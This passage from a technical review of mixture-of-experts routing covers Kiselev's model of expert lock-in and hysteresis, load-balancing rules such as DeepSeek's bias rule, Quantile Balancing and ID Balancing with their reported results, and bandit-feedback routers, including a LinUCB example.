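The threshold applies only to small disturbances. With three or more experts, a lopsided state can be stable well below it. Solving Kiselev's equations for one expert ahead of seven equal ones gives a stable lopsided state from about a = 0.425. At a = 0.5, the router corrects small deviations from equal shares of 12.5%, but if one expert's share rises above about 38%, the loop carries it on to about 94%. A long run of similar text early in training might push a share that high. A layer that passes every test with small disturbances can therefore still lock in after a large one.

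### Why removing the cause does not restore balance

Now let the outside bias h vary, with two experts and a = 0.3. Suppose the early training data favour expert 1, so h is 0.05, and later data favour neither. The table shows expert 1's load as h falls from 0.05 to −0.045 and then returns to zero, slowly enough for the router to settle at each value.

| Outside bias h | Expert 1's load |
|---|---|
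| 0.05 | 96% |
| 0 | 93% |
| −0.02 | 90% |
| −0.04 | 82% |
| −0.045 | 4% |
| −0.02 | 5% |
| 0 | 7% |

Removing the original bias lowers expert 1's load only from 96% to 93%. The favoured state then survives an opposing bias of up to about 0.042, at which point it disappears and the router jumps to the other expert. When the bias returns to zero, the load does not go back to 93%. This dependence on the path taken is called hysteresis. Kiselev gives a formula for the limit:

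H = 2γT(sinh q · cosh q − q), where cosh q = √(a/2γT).

Without reinforcement, a bias of 0.042 would split the tokens about 60/40. If the bias reflects a real difference in quality, a router at h = −0.04 sends 82% of its tokens to the worse expert.

A stronger bias against the favoured expert makes its rival dominant instead, and no value of h makes an even split stable while a stays at 0.3. Restoring balance requires changing the feedback loop, through less reinforcement, more forgetting, a higher temperature or a counter-feedback on load. Kiselev interprets the balancing methods used in practice as changes of this kind.

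### When the experts learn too

In Kiselev's model, the experts do not learn, and the constant a represents every advantage an expert gains from being chosen. Xu and colleagues model the learning directly, for experts that share one target, and find a milder end state. As the experts improve, their shared error shrinks towards zero, and so does the signal that updates the router. The routing weights therefore stop changing before any weight reaches zero. If the experts learn slowly, though, the router can look collapsed for a long time before the weights settle.

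A neglected expert can recover, but slowly, because a small routing weight both weakens the training signal to the expert's score and reduces the effect of any change in that score. With two experts, when the neglected one is better by a constant margin, its recovery time is roughly inversely proportional to its starting weight. Reaching an even split takes about eight times as long from 1% as from 10%.

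Xu and colleagues also tested recovery in a six-layer language model with eight experts per layer and no balancing. They pushed selected experts down to average routing probabilities between 0.5% and 4%, then trained the model for 1,024 more steps. An expert counted as recovered when it was back at 5% in two consecutive checks. Recovery took 796 steps on average, with unrecovered experts counted as 1,024 steps. When the researchers removed the part of the router's training signal that separated the neglected expert from its main rival on the kind of news text where it was used most, recovery took 44 steps longer on average (95% interval 31 to 58).

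So a neglected expert in a small transformer can recover without a balancing method, and having some inputs that suit it seems to help. All the experts in this test had a share of at least 5% before the researchers suppressed them. An expert that had never received much training would probably recover less easily.

### What Kiselev's experiments tested

Kiselev first simulated the scoring rule itself, with batches of tokens and random choices. The average load followed the equation closely, and the hysteresis loop widened with a as predicted. Imbalance began at lower temperatures than the formula gives, because leads grow very slowly near the threshold and each simulation ran for a limited time. In the worked example, a small lead takes about 14 units of time to double at a = 0.3 and about 140 at a = 0.21. These simulations confirm the mathematics, but they do not test whether trained networks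 follow the rule.

In the simplest of three small trained networks, two experts that could each fit only a straight line had to fit a curve with a jump in the middle. With little outside bias, the router split the inputs near the jump and gave each expert one side, but with a strong bias it sent every input to one expert and the error rose.

Another network used hard top-1 routing, which runs only the expert with the highest score. As the bias increased, almost all of its load went to one expert. Hard routing also produced what Kiselev calls dead-router regions, from which the network could hardly return. The smooth model has no equivalent because softmax gives even the less-used expert in the 93/7 example 7% of the tokens, whereas top-1 routing gives none to an expert whose score is always second.

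The last network classified small images of handwritten digits, using top-1 routing to send each image to one of two experts. Outside bias made the load more uneven and lowered test accuracy, and a penalty on uneven load prevented most of the damage. Kiselev deliberately gave each expert only four hidden units, because a wider expert could have solved the task alone, and collapse would then hardly have affected accuracy.

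Kiselev imposed the bias that caused the collapse in all three networks, so none of them shows the model's main prediction, that an even split breaks down through reinforcement alone. Kiselev also did not estimate a or γ for any real MoE layer, so this work doesn't establish whether a large language model is above or below its threshold. The model is best read as proof that softmax and reinforcement are enough to produce lock-in. Shazeer and colleagues' result is better evidence that something like lock-in happens at a useful scale, though they did not test for hysteresis.

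### Specialisation or lock-in

The same loop can also produce a useful division of labour. Shazeer and colleagues describe the growing imbalance as self-reinforcing, but in a footnote they attribute the experts' specialisation and the router's increasingly varied choices to a "virtuous cycle".

The difference lies in how the choice depends on the input. Kiselev's equation leaves this out because neither of its two scores varies from token to token. If half of the tokens are code and half are prose, a router that sends all code to expert 1 and all prose to expert 2 has even loads, although it is completely one-sided about every token. If 93% of the tokens were prose, the same sensible rule would produce loads of 93% and 7%, as in the locked-in example, so load counts alone cannot distinguish this router from a locked-in one.

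*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) explains how training ties an expert to particular tokens. When a token goes to an expert, training adjusts both the router's weights for that expert and the expert's own input weights along the direction of the token's vector. Both sets of weights therefore build up a record of the same tokens. In three open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, experts responded more strongly to tokens that the router had given higher scores.

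This reinforcement can be negative. If using the expert on a token increases the model's error, the update moves the router's list away from that token. Kiselev's rule rewards the chosen expert even when it does badly, so the rule probably overstates how easily a bad choice becomes permanent in a layer that trains on its errors.

Ahrac and colleagues also replaced the trained router with a running average of the tokens each expert had received, plus a correction for load. Each new token went to the experts whose averages were closest to it in direction. This raised training perplexity by only 2.6% in a model with a billion parameters. Much of what a router learns therefore seems to be a summary of its own past choices. Experts can still specialise well this way, but chance choices early in training can affect what the router learns.

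Specialisation matters because experts that all do the same thing waste parameters, as *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) points out. It also warns against expecting the division to match human categories. *RouterInterp* (2026) suggests that each expert typically covers a scattered collection of very narrow topics. An expert with no obvious subject may therefore be highly specialised. This makes specialisation hard to measure in models trained on ordinary text, where, unlike in synthetic data, nobody knows the correct division in advance. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) discusses this problem.

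Uneven load does not prove harm. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a repair that spread the work over more experts. Average accuracy was 66.5% before the repair and 67.8% after, a difference that chance could easily explain. Of the three unrepaired runs, the most concentrated one, which in effect used about one and a half experts, was the most accurate at 71.6%. The study's six runs were enough to rule out a gain of more than about seven points, but too few to rule out a gain of a few points.

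*Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) gives a reason why relying on a few experts can be correct. Its simulations fitted 16 experts to data generated by fewer experts. Models that were free to use experts unevenly could drop the surplus experts after training without losing accuracy, much as Nowlan and Hinton had observed. Models under strong pressure to use all experts equally needed nearly all 16, and the pressure sometimes made training less successful.

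Comparing a large model with a smaller one is a more direct test for harm. If a model with 256 experts does no better than one with 32, but a balanced version with 256 does better than both, the idle experts could have improved performance. In the vowel experiments, eight experts classified no more accurately than four, so the idle ones could have added little.

### A geometric explanation

Routing might also concentrate because of how routers measure similarity. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (Balasubramanian, 2026) makes this argument mainly about attention, the mechanism that determines how much a language model draws on each earlier token. An attention layer scores each candidate token by taking the dot product of two lists of numbers, the query and the token's key. This means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products. The layer then applies softmax to the scores. MoE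 routers usually score experts in the same way.

The dot product is closely related to distance. For a query q and a key k,

‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² − 2q·k + ‖k‖²,

where ‖k‖ is the length of the key. If a softmax used distance instead, the first term would be the same for every candidate and cancel out. The last would cancel only if all keys had the same length. A dot-product router leaves that last term out, so it ignores a penalty that distance would place on long keys.

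Suppose a query is (1, 0) and two keys are A = (1, 0) and B = (3, 0). The dot products are 1 for A and 3 for B, so softmax gives B 88% of the weight, even though A is identical to the query. A softmax over minus half the squared distance would give A 88%.

Balasubramanian hypothesises that a network whose data do not fit this fixed measure compensates during training, and that one result is routing concentrated on a few candidates. In nine pretrained transformers, key lengths varied in every layer. By a quarter of the way through the layers, the most favoured token received over 20% of the attention on average, whereas an even split among 128 tokens would give each under 1%. Similar concentration appeared in networks that route without standard attention. In one of them, Mamba, fixing an input-dependent gate at its average value removed the concentration.

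One of Balasubramanian's results weakens the explanation. In a model that chooses among the outputs of its earlier layers, all keys have the same length, so the dot product and distance rank them identically. The favoured source still received 64% of the weight, compared with 24.5% under an even split. Balasubramanian concludes that varying key lengths are one way of compensating, not the cause. This leaves the vaguer claim that the measure somehow doesn't fit the keys' directions.

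The tests also altered networks after training had finished, so they show which part of the network produces the concentration but not how training led that part to do so. A feedback loop during training could therefore have contributed. Balasubramanian did not test routing among experts and names it as future work.

Kiselev's account implies that, above the threshold, an expert in an MoE layer with a temporary early advantage keeps its lead after the advantage ends. If geometry alone were responsible, the concentration should depend on the scoring rule and the data, and the effect of a temporary advantage should fade.

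To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model from the same starting weights on the same data, briefly favouring a different expert in each. If each copy stays with its early favourite after the favouring stops, the loop is operating. The starting weights have to be identical because different weights would also change the geometry, and either account could then explain why the copies settled on different experts. Researchers could also train another pair that scores experts by distance instead of the dot product. If the concentration disappeared in that pair even though the chosen experts still received more training, that would support the geometric account.

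A test with frozen experts would remove training reinforcement, but its result would be ambiguous. Xu and colleagues show that a router can concentrate on a few frozen experts simply because they give the best answer. If one expert always outputs 0, another always outputs 1 and the target is 1.5, the best mixture puts all the weight on the second, even without an early accident or a poor measure of similarity.

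## Correcting expert load during training

Training software for large MoE models commonly makes the router less likely to choose busy experts. This counter-feedback on load works against training reinforcement and is one of the escapes from lock-in that Kiselev's equations allow.

Developers have two reasons for wanting even loads. An expert that receives few tokens learns little, so its parameters are largely wasted. The experts also run on many processors, and a layer can't finish until its busiest expert has, so an uneven split leaves processors idle. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these two aims can conflict, because the model may need some experts more than others while the hardware always runs best on an even split.

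### A penalty on uneven load

The older method adds a penalty, the auxiliary balancing loss, to the prediction error that training minimises. Its common form is

α × N × Σ fᵢPᵢ,

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is expert i's share of the routing choices in the batch, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gave it, and α sets the strength. Suppose a layer has two experts, each token goes to one of them, and expert 1 receives 80% of the tokens with an average probability of 0.7. With α = 1, the penalty is 2 × (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 1.24. An even split gives 1.

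The formula includes P because training can't adjust f directly. A tiny change to the router's weights usually moves no token to another expert, so f stays the same and its gradient is zero. Training therefore treats f as a constant and lowers P, most strongly for the experts with the largest f. In the example, the downward pressure on expert 1's probability is four times that on expert 2's.

This push does not depend on which tokens suit the expert. If expert 1 is good at code and 80% of the batch is code, reducing the prediction error raises expert 1's probability on code tokens while reducing the penalty lowers it, so the router settles on a value in between. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) warns that stronger balancing can harm the main task when it conflicts with specialisation. Some of the push may also have no effect on load, because the probabilities can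 change without any token changing experts, as Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*. For example, if expert 1's average probability falls to 0.6 but every token stays with the same expert, the penalty still drops from 1.24 to 1.12.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) call the penalty's contribution an interference gradient in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. At DeepSeek, they trained models with α set to 0, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. Small values left the loads very uneven, and large ones made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

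A stronger penalty does not always improve balance, either. Jin, Qiu and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained a model with 768 experts per layer at 2.3 times the usual peak learning rate (*ID Balancing*, 2026). Raising α tenfold increased the prediction loss from about 2.01 to 2.45. It also left some experts with no tokens, while the busiest received more than 50 times the average load. That run and another with α doubled both ended early.

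### DeepSeek's bias rule

Wang and colleagues proposed a method that leaves the training loss alone. Each expert has a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing. The procedure is:

1. Set every bias to zero.
2. For each token in the batch, add the biases to the scores and select the K experts with the highest totals. Weight their outputs by the original scores, without the biases.
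3. Update the network on this batch, treating the biases as constants.
4. Count the tokens each expert received. Lower the bias by a fixed step u if the expert's load was above average, and raise it by u if the load was below average.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the next batch.

Suppose two experts score 0.62 and 0.60 on a token and have biases of −0.015 and +0.010. Their totals are 0.605 and 0.610, so a router that selects one expert picks the second. It then weights that expert's output by 0.60, the score without the bias.

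The biases never enter the output, so they add no gradient of their own, but they still affect what the network learns. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), which describes a model with a later, related rule, notes that changing the selected experts indirectly changes both the output weights and the gradients. In the example, the rule counteracts training reinforcement because the second expert now trains on a token that would otherwise have gone to the first.

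The counts always come from a batch that the router has already processed. If the router used counts from the current batch, later tokens could influence which experts handled earlier ones, and during training the model could learn to infer the next token from that influence. Expert Choice, a method in which experts select tokens rather than the reverse, has such a leak. Wang and colleagues estimate that it could reach 50 bits per token in a nine-layer model with 16 experts, enough to identify the next token. Using counts from the previous batch avoids the leak, but those counts are slightly out of date, which limits how large each correction can be.

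Wang and colleagues measured imbalance by the maximal violation (MaxVio), which is the busiest expert's excess over the average load, divided by the average. A MaxVio of 0.72 means that the busiest expert received 72% more tokens than average. The bias rule balanced the experts far better than the penalty (α = 0.001), with a MaxVio of 0.04 instead of 0.72 in a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.04 instead of 0.52 in one with 3 billion. It improved text prediction only slightly, lowering perplexity by about 0.6% in both models, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger.

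The step u acts as the gain. At 0.0001, the biases took too long to reach useful values, and at 0.01 they kept fluctuating late in training. Wang and colleagues chose 0.001. They also tried a step proportional to the error, which lowered MaxVio from 0.044 to between 0.028 and 0.040 but raised perplexity from 9.50 to between 9.51 and 9.53, so they kept the fixed step.

### The bias as a price

Han and Zhong connect the rule to the assignment problem, a standard problem in operations research. The goal is to assign each of T tokens to K of the E experts so that every expert receives the same number of tokens, L = KT/E, and the total of the chosen scores is as high as possible. The table shows a case with four tokens and two experts, A and B, where each token needs one expert.

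| Token | Score for A | Score for B | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Without balancing, all four tokens go to A, for a total score of 3.00. The best even split sends tokens 3 and 4 to B, since they lose least by moving, for a total of 2.75. Subtracting the same amount, between 0.20 and 0.50, from every token's score for A leads to the same split, because only tokens 3 and 4 prefer A by less than that amount. In optimisation, such an amount is called a dual variable. Han and Zhong show that DeepSeek's biases play this role, with a negative bias lowering an expert's scores and a positive one raising them.

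If the same four tokens came up in every batch, DeepSeek's rule would balance the loads slowly. With u = 0.001, each update lowers A's bias and raises B's, widening the gap between them by 0.002. Token 4 moves to B after 26 updates and token 3 after 101. The loads are then equal, and the biases stop changing.

Han and Zhong first analyse this fixed case, assuming that every token's scores stay the same from batch to batch and that no two totals tie. They prove that a token only ever moves to an expert with a lighter load status, either from an overloaded expert to a balanced or underloaded one, or from a balanced expert to an underloaded one. This is because the biases of two overloaded experts fall by the same amount, which can't change their order for any token. A token can switch between two experts only when their biases change by different amounts, and the less loaded expert's bias then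 rises relative to the other.

Han and Zhong also prove that if u is small enough, every load eventually comes within E − 1 tokens of the target and stays there. With u that small, at most one token can move from any given expert to any other in a single update, so an expert's load changes by at most E − 1 tokens. Their experiments used 64 experts, six active per token, and batches of 262,144 tokens. The target is therefore 6 × 262,144 ÷ 64 = 24,576 tokens per expert, and the bound is ±63 tokens, or about 0.26% of the target.

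However, the guarantee requires u to be less than half the smallest difference between any two tokens' score advantages for the same pair of experts. All these advantages lie between −1 and 1, so with 262,144 tokens, at least two must be within 0.0000077 of each other. DeepSeek's step of 0.001 is therefore at least 260 times too large. Even with a small enough step, real loads would not stay inside the band, because each batch contains different tokens. If each token independently has a 6 in 64 chance of using an expert, that expert's load has a standard deviation of about 149 tokens even when the router is perfectly balanced. The theorem explains why the rule moves tokens in the right direction, but it gives little information about how close a real model gets to the target.

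The second part of the analysis lets the scores vary. It measures regret, which is how much worse in total the biases in use did on the balancing objective than the fixed biases that would do best on average over all possible batches. Han and Zhong show that the expected regret after N batches is at most a constant times (1 + ln N). This factor grows only from 7.9 after 1,000 batches to 12.5 after 100,000, so the average expected regret per batch shrinks towards zero.

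This bound applies to a different version of the rule, in which the correction is proportional to the error and the gain shrinks as 1/n, where n is the batch number. It also assumes that each expert's scores are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The distributions stayed fairly stable in Han and Zhong's trained models, which supports treating them as fixed. Han and Zhong describe the independence of tokens as a simplification, because earlier layers mix information between tokens.

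Neither part includes the feedback that makes balancing necessary. In the theory, past routing has no effect on the scores. Adding a load-driven bias to Kiselev's two-expert model suggests that the bias can make an even split stable again above the lock-in threshold, but only if it acts faster than the reinforcement.

### Han and Zhong's experiments

Han and Zhong compared four methods in models with 1 billion parameters: the penalty, DeepSeek's rule, and two versions with a correction proportional to the error and a gain that shrinks during training as 1/n or 1/√n. They trained 216 models to find good settings and, for each method, reported the model with the lowest validation loss, which is the prediction error on text held back from training. Imbalance is the average deviation of the expert loads from the target.

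| Method | Validation loss | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 3.690 | 0.0744 |
| Gain shrinking as 1/n | 3.682 | 0.0889 |
| DeepSeek's rule | 3.654 | 0.0893 |
| Gain shrinking as 1/√n | 3.646 | 0.0896 |

The more evenly a method spread the load, the worse the model's predictions were. The three bias methods differ so little in balance that their order may be due to chance, but the penalty clearly gave the most even loads and the highest loss.

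Wang and colleagues had found that the penalty gave worse balance than the bias rule, probably because their penalty was much weaker. Han and Zhong's search selected α = 1, a thousand times the value in Wang and colleagues' comparison. That value gave the best validation loss of the six strengths they tried, which is surprising because a large α is supposed to harm prediction. The reason may be that they trained on WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million words from Wikipedia, for 100,000 batches, which repeats the text about 200 times. With that much repetition, a strong penalty could help by keeping the model from fitting the training text too closely, but it could do harm when most of the text is new. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how large an α a commercial model could use without harming prediction.

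### Proportional, integral and derivative control

Engineers who design automatic controls, such as a car's cruise control, commonly combine up to three corrections. The combination is called PID control, after its proportional, integral and derivative parts:

correction = K_P × (current error) + K_I × (sum of the errors so far) + K_D × (change in the error).

The error is the target minus the measurement, and each K is a gain. The proportional part is zero when the error is zero. If the system needs a lasting correction, as when the training data always favour one expert, proportional correction alone therefore leaves some error. The integral part accumulates past errors, so it can maintain a correction at zero error, but it takes time to build up and to unwind after overshooting. The derivative part responds to how the error is changing, which lets it act before a growing error becomes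 large, though it also reacts to noise.

Jin and colleagues use this scheme to classify the balancing rules. DeepSeek's rule is integral, because each bias is a running total of past corrections. It is also fixed-step, since the correction is the same size whether an expert is 1% or 1,000% over its target.

Their own rule, ID Balancing, makes the integral part proportional to the error, which is the difference of target load minus actual load, divided by the target. A derivative part adds to the correction only if the error has grown in the same direction since the last batch. Finally, the rule subtracts the mean bias from each bias, which keeps the biases centred on zero and does not affect routing.

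Suppose four experts have a target of 25 tokens each and receive 40, 30, 20 and 10. In the previous batch they received 35, 35, 20 and 10. The table shows how much each bias changes with DeepSeek's step of 0.001 and with Jin and colleagues' usual gains of 0.006 for both parts.

| Expert | Load | Error | DeepSeek's rule | ID Balancing, integral part | ID Balancing, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
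| 1 | 40 | −0.6 | −0.0010 | −0.0036 | −0.0045 |
| 2 | 30 | −0.2 | −0.0010 | −0.0012 | −0.0009 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.2 | +0.0010 | +0.0012 | +0.0015 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.6 | +0.0010 | +0.0036 | +0.0039 |

Expert 1's error has gone from −0.4 to −0.6, so the derivative part adds 0.006 × −0.2 = −0.0012, for a total of −0.0048. Expert 2's error has shrunk and the other two have not changed, so none of the three gets a derivative correction. The average change is −0.0003, and subtracting it from each expert's change gives the last column. DeepSeek's rule treats experts 1 and 2 alike, although expert 1 is three times as far over the target.

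### Quantile Balancing

A third rule, Quantile Balancing, calculates the bias each expert should have and sets it directly, using the router's scores instead of the token counts. Jianlin Su (苏剑林, 2026) derived it in *MoE World Tour* from the same assignment problem that Han and Zhong use. For each token, the rule finds the total score that an expert has to beat to be selected. It then sets each expert's bias so that the expert would beat this cutoff on exactly its fair share of tokens.

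In the example with loads of 40, 30, 20 and 10, if each token uses one expert and all biases start at zero, Expert 1's score exceeds the cutoff on 40 tokens. Suppose it does so by more than 0.03 on 25 of them. Quantile Balancing sets the expert's bias to about −0.03, which would remove the other 15 tokens if the cutoffs stayed the same. DeepSeek's rule would need 30 updates to lower the bias that far. But all the biases change at once, which moves the cutoffs, so the next batch will not be exactly even.

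Jin and colleagues classify Quantile Balancing as generalised proportional control because it computes the new bias from the current batch rather than from a running total of errors. The label fits only loosely, since an ordinary proportional correction disappears at zero error, whereas Quantile Balancing can keep a large bias once the loads are even.

Su's main argument for Quantile Balancing is that it has no step size to tune. The usual step size of 0.001 suits scores between 0 and 1 but may fail for scores in other ranges. Even with scores between 0 and 1, some layers, particularly the first ones, are hard to balance with any constant step, so designers often leave experts out of the first layers. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports that Muon, an alternative to the usual training optimiser, adds to the difficulty in the first layer. Su found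 that Quantile Balancing balanced the first layer well but had no significant advantage in layers where DeepSeek's rule already worked.

Developers have since applied the method to very large models. In announcing the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, which activates 16 of 896 experts, Kimi (2026) credited the method with removing "a sensitive balancing hyperparameter". Youtu-VL 2.0 keeps separate biases for text and images to balance expert load within each type of input.

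Calculating Quantile Balancing exactly takes a lot of computing resources, because a batch can contain millions of tokens spread over many processors. Su suggests computing a bias for each part of the batch and averaging the results, which generally gives a different answer from using the whole batch. Kimi K3's developers instead pooled approximate counts from all the processors. Neitemeier and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate the exact value and compared it with averaging in a 7.5-billion-parameter model. MaxVio over whole batches was 0.92 with averaging and 0.74 with the exact value, which also improved text prediction on all six benchmarks they reported.

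### Tests with 768 experts

Jin and colleagues tested the four methods in models where each token uses only three of 768 experts per layer, so an average expert receives 0.4% of the tokens. The models had 18.9 billion parameters and trained on 120 billion tokens. The table shows MaxVio at the worst moment in any layer and averaged over training. Underload is the least-used expert's shortfall as a fraction of the average load, so 1 means that expert received no tokens. The last column is the prediction loss over the final 1,000 steps.

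| Method | Worst MaxVio | Average MaxVio | Average underload | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 70.8 | 1.72 | 0.62 | 1.7527 |
| DeepSeek's rule | 211.2 | 1.94 | 0.74 | 1.7426 |
| Quantile Balancing | 31.1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.7432 |
| ID Balancing | 15.3 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 1.7426 |

A MaxVio of 211 means that a single expert was processing 83% of all tokens. This happened early in training under DeepSeek's rule, because its small fixed adjustments could not correct the imbalance quickly enough. By the last 1,000 training steps, its average MaxVio had fallen to 0.73, close to ID Balancing's 0.70. The least-used expert received about 45% of an average load under ID Balancing, compared with 26% under DeepSeek's rule.

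Jin and colleagues were testing their own method, and some of their choices favoured it. They chose its gains by trying several values in this same three-of-768 setting, but ran DeepSeek's rule with a step of 0.001, which its developers had published for a different model. A larger step might have shortened the early overload. The table also leaves out an extra module that predicts several tokens ahead, where the worst MaxVio was 33.4 for ID Balancing and 17.3 for DeepSeek's rule.

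Quantile Balancing did better than ID Balancing in some of the other tests. Its average MaxVio was lower when each token used five or ten experts instead of three. At the raised learning rate, its worst MaxVio was 3.0, compared with 12.0 for ID Balancing.

The benefit of ID Balancing comes almost entirely from the integral part. Without the derivative part, the worst MaxVio was 15.0 and the average 0.80, practically the same as with it. The derivative part mainly reduced overload early in training. Wang and colleagues had already tried scaling the correction to the error in 2024. They may have seen little benefit because they had only 64 experts, too few for overloads of 200 times the average to occur. Jin and colleagues note that LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, uses an update of the same form.

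For the scaling test, Jin and colleagues compared the 18.9-billion-parameter model with one of 69.9 billion, both using ten of 768 experts per token. ID Balancing's worst MaxVio was nearly the same in both, and in the larger model it was about 90% lower than the penalty's. The same gains worked in both models, but the models also differed in depth, width and length of training, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of size.

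After training on 560 billion tokens, the larger model averaged 58.66% on nine benchmarks with ID Balancing, 58.56% with Quantile Balancing, 58.45% with DeepSeek's rule and 58.12% with the penalty. The scores for the three bias methods are too close to choose between them, especially without a measure of how much scores vary between training runs.

### What even load says about routing

Balance measures only whether the experts are getting work, so a router can score well without giving them the right work. For example, a router that picked experts at random would pass every test of balance in this section because its loads would be almost perfectly even, but its experts would have no reason to specialise.

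Uneven loads can also do little visible harm. In Jin and colleagues' main test, DeepSeek's rule sent 83% of the tokens to one expert at its worst moment, yet finished with the same prediction loss as ID Balancing. When they continued training a model with its biases frozen, MaxVio stayed between 6 and 7. With corrections at a thousandth of the usual gains, MaxVio fell to 1.4, but the prediction loss stayed within 0.001 of the frozen model's. The usual gains gave the highest loss of the three. A bias that moves quickly keeps changing which experts handle a given kind of token, and the harm from this may outweigh the benefit of better balance.

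In Neitemeier and colleagues' experiments, balance and prediction did not always improve together. Calculating the quantiles exactly improved both. Adding a second correction, which evens out the load within small groups of tokens, improved balance further but made prediction slightly worse after 100 billion training tokens. In a run of 500 billion tokens, a variant of this correction raised average accuracy from 48.25% to 48.56%, even though balance over whole batches got worse. These results come from one training run per method, so the small differences may be noise.

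Their second correction deals with a weakness of all the bias rules. A batch can be balanced overall while its parts are not, for instance if one part is mostly code and another mostly prose. Each part runs on its own group of processors, so some processors wait even when the totals look balanced. With exact quantiles, MaxVio was 0.74 over whole batches but 5.38 within the parts. The batch is also only a sample of the data. In *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Chen, Li and colleagues criticise existing methods for correcting noisy counts from small batches when the aim is balance over all the data. This noise especially affects DeepSeek's rule, because near the target the direction of each step depends mostly on chance.

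Enforcing an even split also assumes that the data divides evenly among the experts. If 93% of the tokens are prose and a layer has two experts, a rule that enforces equal loads sends almost half of the prose to the expert that handles code. The problem is milder with hundreds of small experts, since many of them can share the prose. But in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, pressure towards equal use sometimes hampered training even when the true experts contributed equally to the data.

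Balancing can also create patterns that look like specialisation. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) examined Kimi-VL, a model for text and images that uses DeepSeek's rule. In normal use, 144 of its experts worked only on images. When the researchers set the biases to zero in the trained model, the number fell to 53, so most of the apparent image specialists were a product of the biases. The eight busiest experts in each layer then handled 54% of the image routing, up from 27%. No test score changed by more than five points, which is within the noise for tests of 120 questions. The experiment can't show how the model would have turned out if trained without balancing.

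The same researchers also switched experts off, a more direct test of whether they matter. Without its biases, Kimi-VL concentrates image tokens on a few experts about as much as Google's Gemma 4 does, and 3.2% of the experts in each model process only images. Switching off all the experts for image tokens lowered Gemma 4's score by 25.5 points and Kimi-VL's by 3.8.

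## Learning only from the module that was chosen

Software that balances expert load has complete information because it can count every expert's tokens. A deployed router that chooses language models by quality, by contrast, gets a score only for the model that answered. Scoring the others would mean running them too, which with ten similarly priced models costs about ten times as much. Panda, Magazine and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive LLM Routing under Budget Constraints*, compare this limited feedback to that in news recommendation, where a click is evidence only about the article on display. It is called bandit feedback, after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler can learn a machine's payout only by playing it.

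### An error that protects itself

Suppose module A succeeds on 80% of requests and module B on 70%. A router tries each module once, then always picks the one with the higher observed success rate.

| First try of A | First try of B | Probability | What the router does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 56% | Breaks a tie |
| Succeeds | Fails | 24% | Uses A permanently |
| Fails | Succeeds | 14% | Uses B permanently |
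| Fails | Fails | 6% | Breaks a tie |

In the third row, A's average is 0, and only another try could raise it. B's average will fall towards 70%, but its one success keeps it above 0, so the router never tries A again. The router loses 10 percentage points from then on. It can't detect the loss from its records, because its estimate for B, the only module in use, keeps getting more accurate.

Overestimates correct themselves, because an overrated module stays in use and its failures lower its average. The 14% is a minimum, since a tie can also end in lock-in. For example, if both modules fail at first and B is the next to succeed, A's average is again stuck at 0.

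A simple repair is to have the router pick a module at random on a fixed share of requests. If that share is 10%, the module with the lower average gets 5% of the traffic. In the unlucky case, that module is A, with one failure on its record. If A then succeeds at its usual rate, its average passes B's 70% after about eight more tries, or 160 requests. By then the router has lost about 15 successes. After that, 5% of requests go to B, which lowers the overall success rate by half a percentage point. The router then loses 50 successes in every 10,000 requests, compared with 1,000 for the locked-in router.

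Nobody knows in advance which routers will start with bad luck, so the risk has to be averaged over many routers. A 14% risk of losing 10 points lowers the average by at least 1.4 points, which makes exploring worthwhile here. But a fixed share of exploration loses more points when the alternative is worse. If B succeeded on only 10% of requests, the same exploration would lose 3.5 points, and the loss would continue long after the router had enough evidence against B. An operator can reduce the share over time, but the router will then be slow to detect improvements in a rarely used module.

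### LinUCB

LinUCB explores more selectively. It is the method behind OrcaRouter's exploration bonus for unfamiliar models, and Panda and colleagues build on it.

The router describes each request by a list of numbers, x. For each module a it keeps a matrix Gₐ, which records the kinds of request the module has handled, and a list bₐ, which records the rewards. Gₐ starts as λ times the identity matrix and bₐ starts at zero. The steps for each request are:

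1. Estimate the module's coefficients as θₐ = Gₐ⁻¹bₐ.
2. Give each module the score xᵀθₐ + α√(xᵀGₐ⁻¹x), where the first term is the predicted reward and the second is the bonus.
3. Use the module with the highest score and observe its reward r.
4. For that module only, add xxᵀ to Gₐ and r·x to bₐ.

With a single feature that always equals 1, and with λ = 1, the score after n tries becomes

successes ÷ (n + 1) + α ÷ √(n + 1).

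In the earlier example of the unlucky start, with α = 2, A's score is 0 + 1.41 = 1.41 and B's is 0.50 + 1.41 = 1.91, so B gets the next request. B's bonus shrinks as it handles more requests. Once B has four successes in six tries, its score is 0.57 + 0.76 = 1.33, which is below A's 1.41, so A gets its second try.

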